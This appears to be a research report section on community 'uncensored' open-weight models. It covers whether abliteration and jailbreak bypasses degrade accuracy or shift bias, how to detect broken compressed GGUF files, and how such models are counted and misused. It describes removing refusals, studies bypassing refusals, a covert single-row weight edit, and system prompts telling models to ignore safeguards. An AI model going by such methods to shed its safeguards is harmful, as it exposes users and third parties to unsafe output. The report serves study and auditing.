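A model can stop refusing a question and still give the answer its user wanted to avoid. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two community uncensored models with their parent models, one from Qwen and one from the American company NVIDIA, on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, points out that a user there might reasonably expect an uncensored model to stop framing these topics as the People's Republic of China (PRC) does.

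The uncensored Qwen model no longer refused any question about 1989, but it still used the PRC's official names as its own description of the events. It also still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, whether Ko asked in traditional Chinese, simplified Chinese or English.

Ko measured the change by giving each model pairs of opposing statements and asking whether each statement was true. The score is the probability that the model answers yes to the statement on Taiwan's side minus the probability that it does so for the one on the PRC's side. It runs from −1 to +1, and a model that answers yes to everything scores zero. Ko chose the +1 end to match the constitution of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so the scale reflects one side's view of a political dispute. This does not affect the comparison between a model and its modified version.

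The uncensored Qwen model scored 0.21 to 0.34 higher than its parent. Uncensoring changed the NVIDIA model's scores by at most 0.06, mainly because the uncensored version answered yes more often to statements on both sides. The writing system had a much larger effect. The original NVIDIA model's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the PRC was 0.91 in simplified characters and 0.06 in traditional ones.

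The Qwen model could give the other answer. When Ko added four sentences of general instructions, the uncensored version scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Weakening a model's refusals does not add information to the model or change its default answer, so a user who expects a different view may have to ask for it.

It is harder to test whether answers are correct. Checking a dangerous answer takes an expert, and there may be no safe way to publish the right one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to decline school math problems and multiple-choice biology questions, bypassed those refusals in eight ways, and marked the answers. They already knew how well each model did before it learned to refuse, so they could calculate how much accuracy it had lost:

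share of accuracy lost = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) ÷ original accuracy

The accuracy after the bypass covers only the questions the model answered, so remaining refusals do not lower it. A model that originally solved 90 percent of the problems and now solves 45 percent of those it answers has lost half its accuracy.

The losses ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. How often a method got an answer did not clearly correlate with how often that answer was right.

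One question in the study concerns two workers who are paid in cargo. When the question was worded harmlessly, the model correctly found that the first worker earns 20 kilograms more than the second after 20 shipments. The researchers then reworded the same problem so that the model would refuse it, and bypassed the refusal. The model gave a detailed explanation but reached the wrong answer, 7 kilograms. A test that recorded only whether the model answered would count this as a success.

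Earlier findings on such losses were mixed. Nikolić and colleagues cite one study from 2024 that found a drop in performance and another that found little change, though the second tried only one method.

These figures do not carry over directly to uncensored models. The largest losses came from methods that rewrite the user's request, whereas the publisher of an uncensored model changes the weights instead. Further training, which is closer to what some publishers do, largely preserved accuracy, which gives some support to the view that a model can lose its refusals and keep its ability. But Nikolić and colleagues removed refusals they had only just added, which may be easier than undoing a developer's own safety training.

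A model may also be willing to do a task that it was never good at. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) found that once refusals were near zero, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded at a programming task 88 to 97 percent of the time, while one with 3 billion succeeded only 25 to 48 percent of the time. A low success rate like this does not necessarily mean that the modification damaged the small model, because the original may have been no better.

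*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) combines compliance and accuracy in one figure by multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on related questions with known answers. A model that answers 80 percent of requests and is right half the time scores 40 percent, the same as one that answers half of them and is right 80 percent of the time. The figure is only an estimate, because a model may be more or less accurate on the requests it used to refuse than on the test questions.

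### Whether the parent's ability survives

Sokhansanj concludes that "there is no need to trade model capability for dealignment", his term for removing safety training. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Uncensored models comply with far more unsafe requests than original models do.
2. They rarely produce errors or nonsense.
3. They perform about as well as original models on harmless tasks.
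4. Removing a model's safeguards therefore costs it no ability.

His experiment supports the first step, but compliance is weak evidence of ability. Many of the requests are for short pieces of writing, such as a misleading post or notice, that a fairly poor model could produce. The judge assessed whether each answer complied, not whether it was accurate.

The second step is also true, since 3.2 percent of the uncensored models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the originals produced none. Removing refusals may not have caused this deterioration, however. Twelve of the 20 uncensored models were GGUF conversions and none of the five originals was, so compression or a bad conversion could be responsible.

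A bigger problem is that a model can lose ability and still be fluent, like the compressed Granite model that no longer recognized the word "dirge". Sokhansanj's error count would not detect that kind of damage.

The third step would do much to settle the question, but Sokhansanj describes no test on harmless tasks. He cites earlier research in which similar changes did little harm to general performance. That makes the claim plausible but does not establish it for these 20 models. His main comparison could not have revealed a loss of ability either, because, judging by their names, only about four of the 20 were made from any of the five original models in the comparison. His experiment therefore did not test his conclusion, though it may well be right for many uncensored models.

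Newer studies that compare a modified model with its parent have mixed results. Wuhrmann and colleagues report that their modified Llama model largely kept its general abilities but became less truthful, and they describe the effect on its court work as close to neutral. However, their automated judges agreed only roughly on the quality of the translations and summaries, so they left quality out of their main results. The evidence that the court would get equally good translations is therefore weaker than the evidence that it would get fewer refusals.

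A modified model can also keep its abilities but behave differently from the original. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task unrelated to safety. Two original models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, and a community uncensored version of each predicted whether stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. All four models received the same analysts' notes on 60 companies over 18 weeks and made each prediction five times, for 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused the task, so the modification had no refusals to remove.

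The uncensored Gemma model predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its parent, and the uncensored Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticize their own predictions. Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market, so the optimism was not a sign of better or worse judgment.

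Loss of ability does not explain the change. All four models returned their answers in the required format every time, and the two Qwen models had identical results on Fafuła's other checks of instruction-following. The uncensored Gemma model did slightly worse than its parent, naming a specific price or level that would change its answer in 85 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent. A user who tested only instruction-following would have found almost nothing wrong with the uncensored models.

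Both uncensored models came from the same publisher, so other publishers' models may not show the same optimism. But the result shows that "the same model without the refusals" can be an inaccurate description even when the modification goes well.

The uncensored Gemma release that Fafuła tested also included an outdated chat template, which wrapped the model's general instructions in stray brackets and code. Fafuła discovered this by checking the exact text that each model received, then discarded the run and repeated it with the same weights and the parent model's template. Without that check, Fafuła would have attributed any effect of the garbled instructions to the removal of refusals.

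## How users can detect a faulty model

A user who suspects a model is faulty can start with checks that take seconds and move to slower ones only if the suspicion remains. The quick checks reveal missing parts and complete failure. Detecting partial damage is harder and usually requires a better copy of the same model for comparison.

### Before running the model

A repository's file list should show a non-empty weights file, a configuration file and tokenizer files, or a single GGUF file in place of them all. Users can calculate the average number of bits per weight by multiplying the size of the weights file in bytes by eight and dividing by the number of parameters. This would expose a misleading "two-bit" label, like the one on Ollama's half-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, before the user downloads the model.

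A GGUF file's metadata comes at the start, so software can download it without the rest of the file. Liu and Tsai read the metadata of files from 198 repositories by downloading 8 to 16 megabytes of each file instead of several gigabytes. The metadata can show whether a file has a chat template, whether it has the text-splitting field that older files lack, and whether the converter used an importance matrix. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 62 files had a record of an importance matrix. A two-bit or three-bit file without this record is worth testing, but it isn't necessarily faulty, because the converter can choose to leave the record out and some files made without a matrix work.

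After downloading a model, the user can compare the file's checksum with the one on the hub. A mismatch means the file is incomplete or different, but a file with a matching checksum can still be faulty. Patodiya downloaded five of the failing Ollama files again in October 2026 and found them identical to the August copies, so their checksums would have matched all along. A digital signature also identifies who signed the file, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can validly sign an altered file.

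### Loading and a few known questions

If the model loads, the software can read the files and supports the architecture. The user can then ask a few questions that a working copy would almost certainly answer correctly.

Users can detect a total collapse with very few questions. In Patodiya's audit, any three of the 15 easy programming tasks would have singled out the four failing Qwen files and the failing Phi file. The three-bit Llama file was harder to catch because it solved two of the 15. Between 31 and 87 percent of the smaller selections would have missed it, depending on the number of tasks.

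The questions also need to be easy. A user who sees a small model get three hard questions wrong has learned almost nothing about whether the file is faulty, because a sound model might fail them too. If Patodiya had drawn 15 tasks at random from the full benchmark of 164, 94 percent of the resulting tests would have wrongly flagged at least one of 23 sound model files.

Poor marking can also make a test misleading. Singh and colleagues at first accepted only one exact synonym for each rare word, and even the uncompressed models scored only 19 to 46 percent. When the researchers accepted about seven synonyms or phrases per word, in any grammatical form, the scores rose to between 62 and 94 percent. A score can even improve as a model gets worse. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used a requested word in 60 percent of its outputs before compression and in 71 percent after compression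 to two bits, partly because the compressed copy repeated the word mechanically.

If the answers are bad, the user should next check the chat template, since a wrong one can make a model with good weights answer badly. The user should compare the exact text that reaches the model with the format in the original developer's documentation.

### Output statistics

Software can check a model's answers for signs of a fault without a list of correct answers. Two simple signs are answers that continue to the length limit and answers that repeat themselves. Patodiya measured repetition by finding the most frequent six-word sequence in an answer, multiplying its count by six and dividing by the number of words. A 60-word answer in which one sequence appears five times scores 0.5.

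Patodiya then flagged every file that hit the limit on at least 30 percent of the tasks or had an average repetition score of at least 0.3. This rule caught four of the seven non-functional files and flagged six others. Four of those six were hardly false alarms, since they were versions of a small DeepSeek coding model that solved at most 16 of the 164 benchmark tasks.

The rule's bigger weakness is that it missed three faulty models. Their answers never hit the length limit, and a repetition threshold low enough to catch any of them would also have flagged at least 4.4 percent of the healthy files. Output statistics take almost no effort to compute once the model has answered some questions, but normal-looking statistics are weak evidence that a model works.

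### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no questions, only some sample text and a reference model. If a model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity can reveal a general collapse but miss the loss of a narrow ability, because good predictions on some tokens can offset bad ones on others. A model that gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. So does a model that gives the first token 1/2 and the second 1/50, even though it is far worse at predicting the second.

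Patodiya measured five of the seven failing files, and their perplexity was between 27 and 5,700 times that of the uncompressed models. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B show how perplexity compares with actual performance:

| Conversion | Perplexity relative to the 16-bit model | Benchmark tasks solved (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit, from Ollama | 1.05 times | 132 |
| Q2_K, uncalibrated | 5,700 times | 0 |
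| Q3_K_S, uncalibrated | 80 times | 0 |
| Q3_K_M, uncalibrated | 29 times | 0 |
| Q3_K_L, uncalibrated | 32 times | 0 |
| Q2_K, calibrated | 1.3 times | 106 to 113 |
| Q3_K_M, calibrated | 6 times | 76 to 89 |
| Q3_K_S, calibrated | 19 times | at most 30 |

Any threshold between 10 and 25 times the original perplexity would have caught all five failures. This is better than the output statistics did, but Patodiya chose the range after seeing the results. The audit did not measure the perplexity of the two failing Llama files or of most of the healthy ones, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The calibrated Q3_K_M file solved about half the tasks at six times the original perplexity, so a high figure is not conclusive.

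No fixed perplexity marks a model as faulty, so the useful measure is how much perplexity has changed from the original model. Singh and colleagues found that a three-bit Qwen2.5-3B and an uncompressed Qwen2.5-0.5B, which use the same tokenizer, had nearly equal perplexities of 15.4 and 15.3. The 3B model, which compression had damaged, defined 47 percent of the rare words tested, while the smaller, undamaged model defined 68 percent. Across nine sets of files, larger rises in perplexity from the original usually went with larger losses in the number of words the model could define.

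Comparing perplexity scores works less well for fine-tunes and merges. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool, scores are not directly comparable between models, and fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even when people prefer the result. A moderate rise over the parent model is therefore no reason to reject an uncensored model, but a rise into the hundreds of thousands is, as in the failed merge of Qwen's math and coding models. To check only whether compression damaged a fine-tune, users can compare the compressed version with the 16-bit version of the same fine-tune.

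### The 15-task screen

The most direct check is to give the model real work and score the results automatically. Patodiya built such a test for coding models and released it as quantcheck.

To choose the tasks, Patodiya started with 24 versions of the Qwen2.5-Coder models, ranging from half a billion to 7 billion parameters and from two to 16 bits. One was a known failure, and the other 23 were healthy. Patodiya identified 39 of the 164 benchmark tasks that all 23 healthy versions solved, and used the first 15 by identifier as the screen. Every healthy version in this group therefore scores 15, and the known failure scored zero.

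The screen first flags any file that solves fewer than nine tasks. It then compares the file with copies of the same model at higher precision. If those copies typically solve at least eight tasks and the file solves no more than two, the screen marks the file as suspect. This comparison distinguishes a bad file from a model that was never good at programming. Generating the answers for one file took between 12 and 105 seconds on a consumer graphics card, with a median of about 30 seconds.

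The screen flagged seven of the 305 Ollama files, and the full benchmark confirmed that all seven were non-functional. Patodiya also checked for failures that the screen had missed by giving 49 other tasks to 66 of the files that had passed, and found none. A file that solves 17 different tasks has solved more than 10 percent of the benchmark, so it can't be non-functional. Fifty of the 66 files solved at least 17 of the new tasks, 14 more reached 17 when their screening tasks were included, and the other two solved 65 and 44 tasks on the full benchmark.

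The screen could still miss some non-functional files. Ten of the 66 files came from an earlier selection that Patodiya had not recorded, so only the 56 random draws support a statistical estimate. With 95 percent confidence, at most 22 of the 223 files they represent (9.9 percent) are non-functional, and the true number may well be zero. The bound is high because the sample is small and because Ollama had replaced one file before the check, so Patodiya cautiously counted the old version as a failure.

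A more serious weakness is that the screen can miss partial damage. The two-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 easy tasks and would pass comfortably, but it solved only 10 of the 49 other tasks, while a four-bit version solved 28. The screen can identify a useless file, but a user who wants to know how much ability a file has lost needs the full benchmark. For a model that solves about half its tasks, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points with 15 tasks and 8 with 164.

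The comparison also fails if every copy of a model does badly. Each of the 12 Ollama files of DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, including the uncompressed one, solved between one and six of the 15 tasks. The screen flagged them for their low scores but could not classify them as suspects, because there was no good copy to compare them with. The uncompressed file solved about 10 percent of the full benchmark. DeepSeek reports 65 percent on the original version of that benchmark, using its own prompt, so all 12 files may well be faulty.

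When every model fails the same question, the fault is more likely to be in the question or the marking than in the models. In this test, the marking software initially failed every file on one of the 15 tasks because its checks timed out. With more careful marking, 275 of the 305 files passed that task, and the number of files scoring below nine fell from 50 to 39. The same seven files remained suspect.

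The screen covers only Python programming, but a user can make a similar test for translation, summarizing or any other task by collecting questions that a good copy of the model always answers correctly and putting them to the doubtful copy. For a compressed uncensored model, it is best to test the original model at the same compression level too. If both do badly, compression is the likely cause. If only the uncensored model does badly, the cause may be the modification or that particular conversion.

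### Rebuilding a file

To find out whether a failing file is damaged or was made with a bad recipe, a user can repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare each named block of weights in the two files.

Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of published files that an outsider can reproduce exactly, bit for bit:

Independent Verifiability Rate = files an outsider can reproduce exactly ÷ files examined

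A file counted only if its publisher had released or recorded everything needed to rebuild it, including the original weights, any importance matrix, the version of the conversion software and the build environment. None of the 198 files qualified. This mainly reflects record-keeping, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment and only 19 model cards named even the version of llama.cpp.

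Outsiders can recover much of the missing information. Liu and Tsai found that the original weights and any importance matrix were publicly available for 148 of the 198 repositories, although for some fine-tunes they may have counted the parent model's weights. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself has to include a full-precision copy. The file's metadata records the precision of each block, and an outsider can try likely build environments until one produces a matching file. This worked for every file in Liu and Tsai's rebuilding trial except one, which came from an older version of llama.cpp.

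A missing importance matrix is harder to replace. The values Liu and Tsai recomputed typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005 percent, but that was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks in the converted file. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to supply the matrix.

### Origin and function

Rebuilding a file tests whether it is a faithful conversion of the model named as its source. The result doesn't show whether the file works, and a working file isn't necessarily a faithful conversion. The failing files that Patodiya rebuilt were faithful conversions.

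Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row of weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A functional test that relies on an ordinary benchmark would probably miss a change like this. Comparing the model with an exact rebuild from the original weights would expose it. But a rebuild can't detect a fault or a deliberate trap that was already in the original weights, because a faithful conversion would preserve it.

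Some tests of a model's origin don't require access to its files. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to infer whether one model derives from another by comparing their outputs, because a derivative's outputs usually remain similar to its parent's. This could help a user whose model card names no parent, but it would not show whether the derivative works well.

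### Models that run on someone else's computer

Some people pay a company to run an open-weight model and never see its files. The company could save money by using a heavily compressed copy or a cheaper model. Users can check for this with statistical tests that compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares a service's answers with those of a reference model. It collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and counts how many characters differ between pairs of answers. If answers from different sources differ significantly more than answers from the same source, the service is probably not running the reference model in the same way. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical distortion 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 commercial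 Llama services tested gave measurably different answers from Meta's own weights.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model (typically 100, according to *DiFR* (2025)) and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service is running the same model, every rank should be about equally common over many prompts.

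Honest companies choose different settings for randomness and may add their own instructions to each conversation, which complicates both tests. When *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted the two tests to allow for these differences, neither could detect a company that secretly sent 10 percent of 200 requests to another model. The paper's own method first corrects for any shift that affects all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unlikely. It wrongly flagged 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. In 13 of 16 trials with different substitute models and request settings, it detected the 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time, but in one trial it never detected the substitution.

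A good four-bit copy may also give different answers from the reference, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. A pass also does not guarantee that the service is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that the test by Gao and colleagues covers only the answers in the sample. A service will also pass if it runs the same broken file as the reference.

### Downloads, likes and reputation

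Popularity is a poor guide to a model's quality, but it is the easiest thing to check, and most users choose a model without any of these tests. Among the 500 sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues tested, the correlation between popularity and performance was between 0.07 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their test data was mostly English, which may have weakened the correlation by lowering the scores of popular models in other languages.

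*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what distinguishes popular models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded 10% of models had longer model cards than the bottom 80% (a median of 451 words versus 234), more example code and more links to papers. The study did not test whether any of the models worked. Good documentation may attract users, or popular publishers may write more of it.

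Likes are too rare to help users judge most models. Of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes, only 66,909 (7 percent) had two or more likes. Downloads are more common, but some are automated, and Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between downloads and likes.

Discussion threads can be much more useful. After Patodiya reported the failing Qwen files on GitHub, another user reproduced one of the failures on a different kind of machine and correctly suggested that missing calibration might be the cause. But Liu and colleagues found that only 60 of 1,280 top-ranked models on Hugging Face had at least 50 threads. Of the 662 threads they read in detail, 36 mentioned bugs or errors, while 137 were about access and licensing. A detailed complaint is a good reason to test a file, but a lack of complaints about an obscure model is little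 evidence that it works.

A publisher's reputation doesn't guarantee that a file works. Ollama and the well-known repackager TheBloke have both published files that performed badly as downloaded. The compression levels that the original developer offers are a more specific sign. The Qwen team published only two of the four low-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and both worked in Patodiya's tests. When a developer skips a level that a repackager offers, the user has some reason to test the repackager's file first.

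### An example: a three-bit coding model

Suppose a user with an old laptop wants help with short Python programs and downloads Ollama's Q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Patodiya's results show how most of the checks would turn out.

| Check | Result for this file | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | matches | a faulty download or a changed file |
| Metadata | no importance matrix recorded | calibration, which often helps but is no guarantee |
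| Loading | no error | a missing part or incompatible software |
| Three easy tasks | all wrong | no total collapse, but partial damage still possible |
| Output statistics | below the warning thresholds | a likely collapse, or a wrong chat template |
| Perplexity | 333, against 11.5 for the original | a fault in the template, or damage too narrow to show |
| 15-task screen | 0, against 15 for a four-bit version | a usable file if the scores were close |
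| Rebuild | identical weights | a damaged file or a different recipe |

The first three checks would give the user no clear reason to worry. The easy tasks reveal a problem but not its cause, which could be the weights, the template or the software. Because the output statistics are normal, the user might then be tempted to blame the wording of the questions.

The perplexity test uses plain text without a chat template, so a wrong template can't explain a result 29 times the original. The fault must be in the weights, the tokenizer or the software. The test requires the original model, though, which takes up about 6 gigabytes and may not fit on the laptop. The user can instead go directly to the 15-task screen. The four-bit version's perfect score there shows that the model, the software and the test all work, so the problem must be in the three-bit file.

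The user can stop there and keep a four-bit version, which may not be much larger. A rebuild is worthwhile only for someone who wants to get the file fixed.

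## What faulty models mean for research on misuse

Researchers who study the misuse of open-weight models often begin by counting the uncensored ones. A repository with an empty weights file counts the same as a working model. How much this matters depends on the research question, because a published file is several steps away from any harm.

The uncensored Mistral model that 10a Labs followed from its release to the software built on it illustrates these steps.

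| Unit | Meaning | Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | one published entry on a hub | the original and 73 repackaged copies |
| Distinct model | one set of trained weights, however many copies exist | 1 |
| Working model | a model that can do what people use it for | unknown, as 10a Labs ran no test |
| Download | a request that the hub counts | no figure given |
| Deployment | software or a service set up to run the model | 77 GitHub projects that use the model or Venice's paid service |
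| Harmful use | a person doing harm with the model's help | no case reported, though at least one project imitates WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals |

A census of the hub would count 74 repositories here, but they all derive from one uncensored model. Each unit also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can count repositories by reading a hub's pages, but they have to run a model to learn whether it works. Internet scans can find deployments, but establishing harmful use requires a police case, a victim's report or a credible account from the user. No known study follows a sample of uncensored models through all six.

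### Three counts of uncensored models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories with certain keywords in their names, tags or model cards, then removed models that don't generate text. By September 2025, this method had identified 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Keywords such as "uncensored" are good signs that a publisher meant to remove refusals, but others, such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe", are much weaker. For example, a model trained to play fictional characters may keep all its refusals. The search would also miss an uncensored model whose publisher described it in other words.

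In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find uncensored models that are not advertised as uncensored. They collected 17,104 models and linked each one to the parent models and training datasets named in its metadata. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, and trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and links. A model with an uncensored parent and a training set full of harmful answers would probably count as uncensored, even if its card did not mention refusals. The network identified 11,598 uncensored models.

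The network correctly classified 98.9 percent of the models that the researchers had labeled themselves, compared with 74.2 percent for simple keyword matching. But these were fairly easy cases, because most of the uncensored examples carried an "uncensored" tag and the censored ones came from organizations that described their safety training. The network may do worse on models with little documentation, which are the ones it was meant to find.

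Lin and colleagues also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models that the network had labeled uncensored, and they report that all 84 were uncensored. This sample does not represent the whole list. They drew 48 of the models at random, 12 from each of four groups (trained, abliterated, merged and compressed), and the other 36 were apparently parents of those 48. Compressed copies make up about three-quarters of the full list but only a quarter of the 48.

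The definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how many models people have uncensored. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards, so their list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that was released without moderation and had no refusals to remove. It also includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, older models from the research group EleutherAI. This definition makes sense for a study of what criminals could use, since sellers of WormGPT claimed it ran on GPT-J.

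10a Labs gathered 17,727 candidate repositories by searching for keywords and collecting everything from 15 prolific accounts, then used GPT-5 to classify them. GPT-5 rejected 30.3 percent as false matches and kept 12,360: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, which are not models.

No one checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so its precision (the share of the repositories it kept that are relevant) and recall (the share of all relevant repositories that it found) are unknown. If its precision were 90 percent, more than 1,200 of the 12,360 repositories it kept would be mistakes.

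| | Keywords | Inferred lineage | AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed or converted copies | at least 54% | 75% | 66% |
| Models tested | 20 | 84 | none |

These totals do not form a trend. The lineage census ended before the keyword census but found more models because it used a different definition. In all three censuses, most of the entries are copies. In the newest, the average original had 2.4 copies, but the 192 models from one account, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 copies between them. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two each.

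About 3,500, or 4,000 with merges, is therefore a better starting point than 12,000 for estimating the number of separate uncensored models. Even these lower counts may include misclassified models, repeated uploads and models that don't work.

### Downloads and the accounts behind them

Download counts give some idea of which models people choose. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 repositories that had no figure. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. However, seven models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI account for about 40 percent of these. The average is also unrepresentative, because only 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

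A few accounts receive most downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5 accounts had 60.6 percent, the top 10 had 76.8 percent and the top 20 had 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes over 60 percent to the top 5 *percent* of accounts. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8 percent of downloads. 10a Labs repeats the mistake and also describes the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

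The largest account, mradermacher, had 1,593 repositories and 9.2 million downloads. It repackages models, so its popularity mostly shows where people get convenient copies, not who removes refusals well. Its download total may also be inflated because the hub counts downloads of each GGUF file separately.

The download figures also contain an unexplained conflict. Sokhansanj reports 2.76 million downloads for all the GGUF repositories he could classify, less than a third of mradermacher's total, yet all seven of the mradermacher models he tested were GGUF files. His conclusion that compressed models receive only about 10 percent of downloads is therefore doubtful. Their share matters because compressed files are the most exposed to the conversion faults that Patodiya found.

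Even the direction of change in download counts can mislead. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, users report that some all-time totals have fallen. Hugging Face may be correcting its records, but outsiders can't tell whether it is.

Sokhansanj suggests that downloads are concentrated because reliable uncensored models take skill to make and users prefer publishers with a good reputation. If he is right, users download broken models less often than the share of broken repositories suggests. Suppose 5 percent of the top 20 accounts' repositories are broken and 50 percent of everyone else's. The top 20 have 54 percent of the repositories, so about 26 percent of all repositories would be broken. But if downloads were spread evenly across the repositories in each group, only about 11 percent of downloads would be of broken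 models.

No one has measured either failure rate. One bad conversion script could damage hundreds of models at once, because three accounts made 52 percent of the copies in the 10a Labs census.

### Evidence of real use

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75 percent ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

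Lin and colleagues found 229 such projects. Two security professionals reviewed them and classed only 14 (6 percent) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling and none of them hacking tools. The two percentages therefore measure different things. Both counts rest mainly on descriptions and code, so either could include projects that never worked.

The projects rely on a narrow selection of models. Of those that 10a Labs found, 30 percent use models from the Dolphin family, and 43 percent mention Ollama in their instructions. Developers seem to choose models they can install with one command. Such popular models are probably less likely to be broken than a model from a random repository, although Patodiya's audit of the Ollama library does not establish this for Dolphin.

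Paid services are better evidence that a model works. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used uncensored models, most often for sexual role-play. On the discussion server of one such site, Muah.AI, 183 accounts reported paying for a subscription, which started at $19.99 a month. Customers would be unlikely to keep paying for gibberish, but their payments are not evidence that the same models can write working malware.

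Internet scans can find models running on servers. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama. More than a third appeared only once. At least 201, or about one in 870, had standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore the model's safeguards, but the scan could detect only some of the instructions. A user can also give such instructions to an ordinary model, so their presence doesn't show that the model itself is uncensored.

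Of the compression formats SentinelLABS observed, 72 percent were four-bit, while all seven non-functional files in Patodiya's audit were two-bit or three-bit. Total collapse from compression may therefore be uncommon among the models people run.

Carrier Management (2026) quotes a SentinelOne researcher who called some uses of these servers legitimate and some "obviously criminal". The published scan describes how people set up their servers, not what they asked the models to do.

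Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four decoy Ollama servers and recorded the requests they received. In 84 days the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, though some tried to install cryptocurrency miners or manipulate the model with prompts. One address sent 63,690 requests, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were involved. The study is evidence that people look for exposed servers to exploit, but it does not show that uncensored models help them do harm, because the decoys advertised ordinary models and had no real model running.

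Harmful use is the hardest to observe, because these models run on private computers and their developers can't monitor them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models, and that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. These accounts suggest that people try to misuse the models, but they don't establish whether the answers were correct or whether anyone acted on them.

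*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. The total covers AI tools of all kinds, so without a breakdown it can't be used to estimate the harm done with uncensored models.

### How broken answers distort compliance rates

Faulty models can also bias the tests that researchers use to measure willingness to answer. Suppose a share *b* of a model's answers is broken, and the model complies in a share *c* of the rest. If the researcher scores broken answers as non-compliance, then

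measured compliance = (1 − b) × c

Sokhansanj scored answers this way. For the 20 uncensored models, he reported 80.0 percent compliance and 3.2 percent errors or nonsense, which implies a compliance rate of 0.800 ÷ 0.968, or 82.6 percent, among the working answers. The correction makes the models look slightly more compliant.

None of the 20 models failed completely. Each answered 50 requests, so a model that produced only errors or nonsense would have given 50 broken answers by itself. About 32 of the 1,000 answers from all 20 models were broken, though this count excludes answers that were fluent but wrong.

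Lin and colleagues instead searched the answers for 227 refusal phrases, a method that scores most gibberish as compliance. The formula then becomes

measured compliance = (1 − b) × c + b

The following table shows both results for a model that complies in 80 percent of its working answers.

| Share of answers broken | Broken answers scored as non-compliance | Broken answers scored as compliance |
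|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 82% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% |

Phrase matching counts broken answers as compliance, so it overstates the share of all answers that comply by exactly the share that are broken. The error is proportionally largest for cautious models. If 30 percent of a model's answers are broken and it complies in 20 percent of the rest, it complies in 14 percent of all answers, but phrase matching gives 44 percent. A researcher could mistake the damage for weakened refusals.

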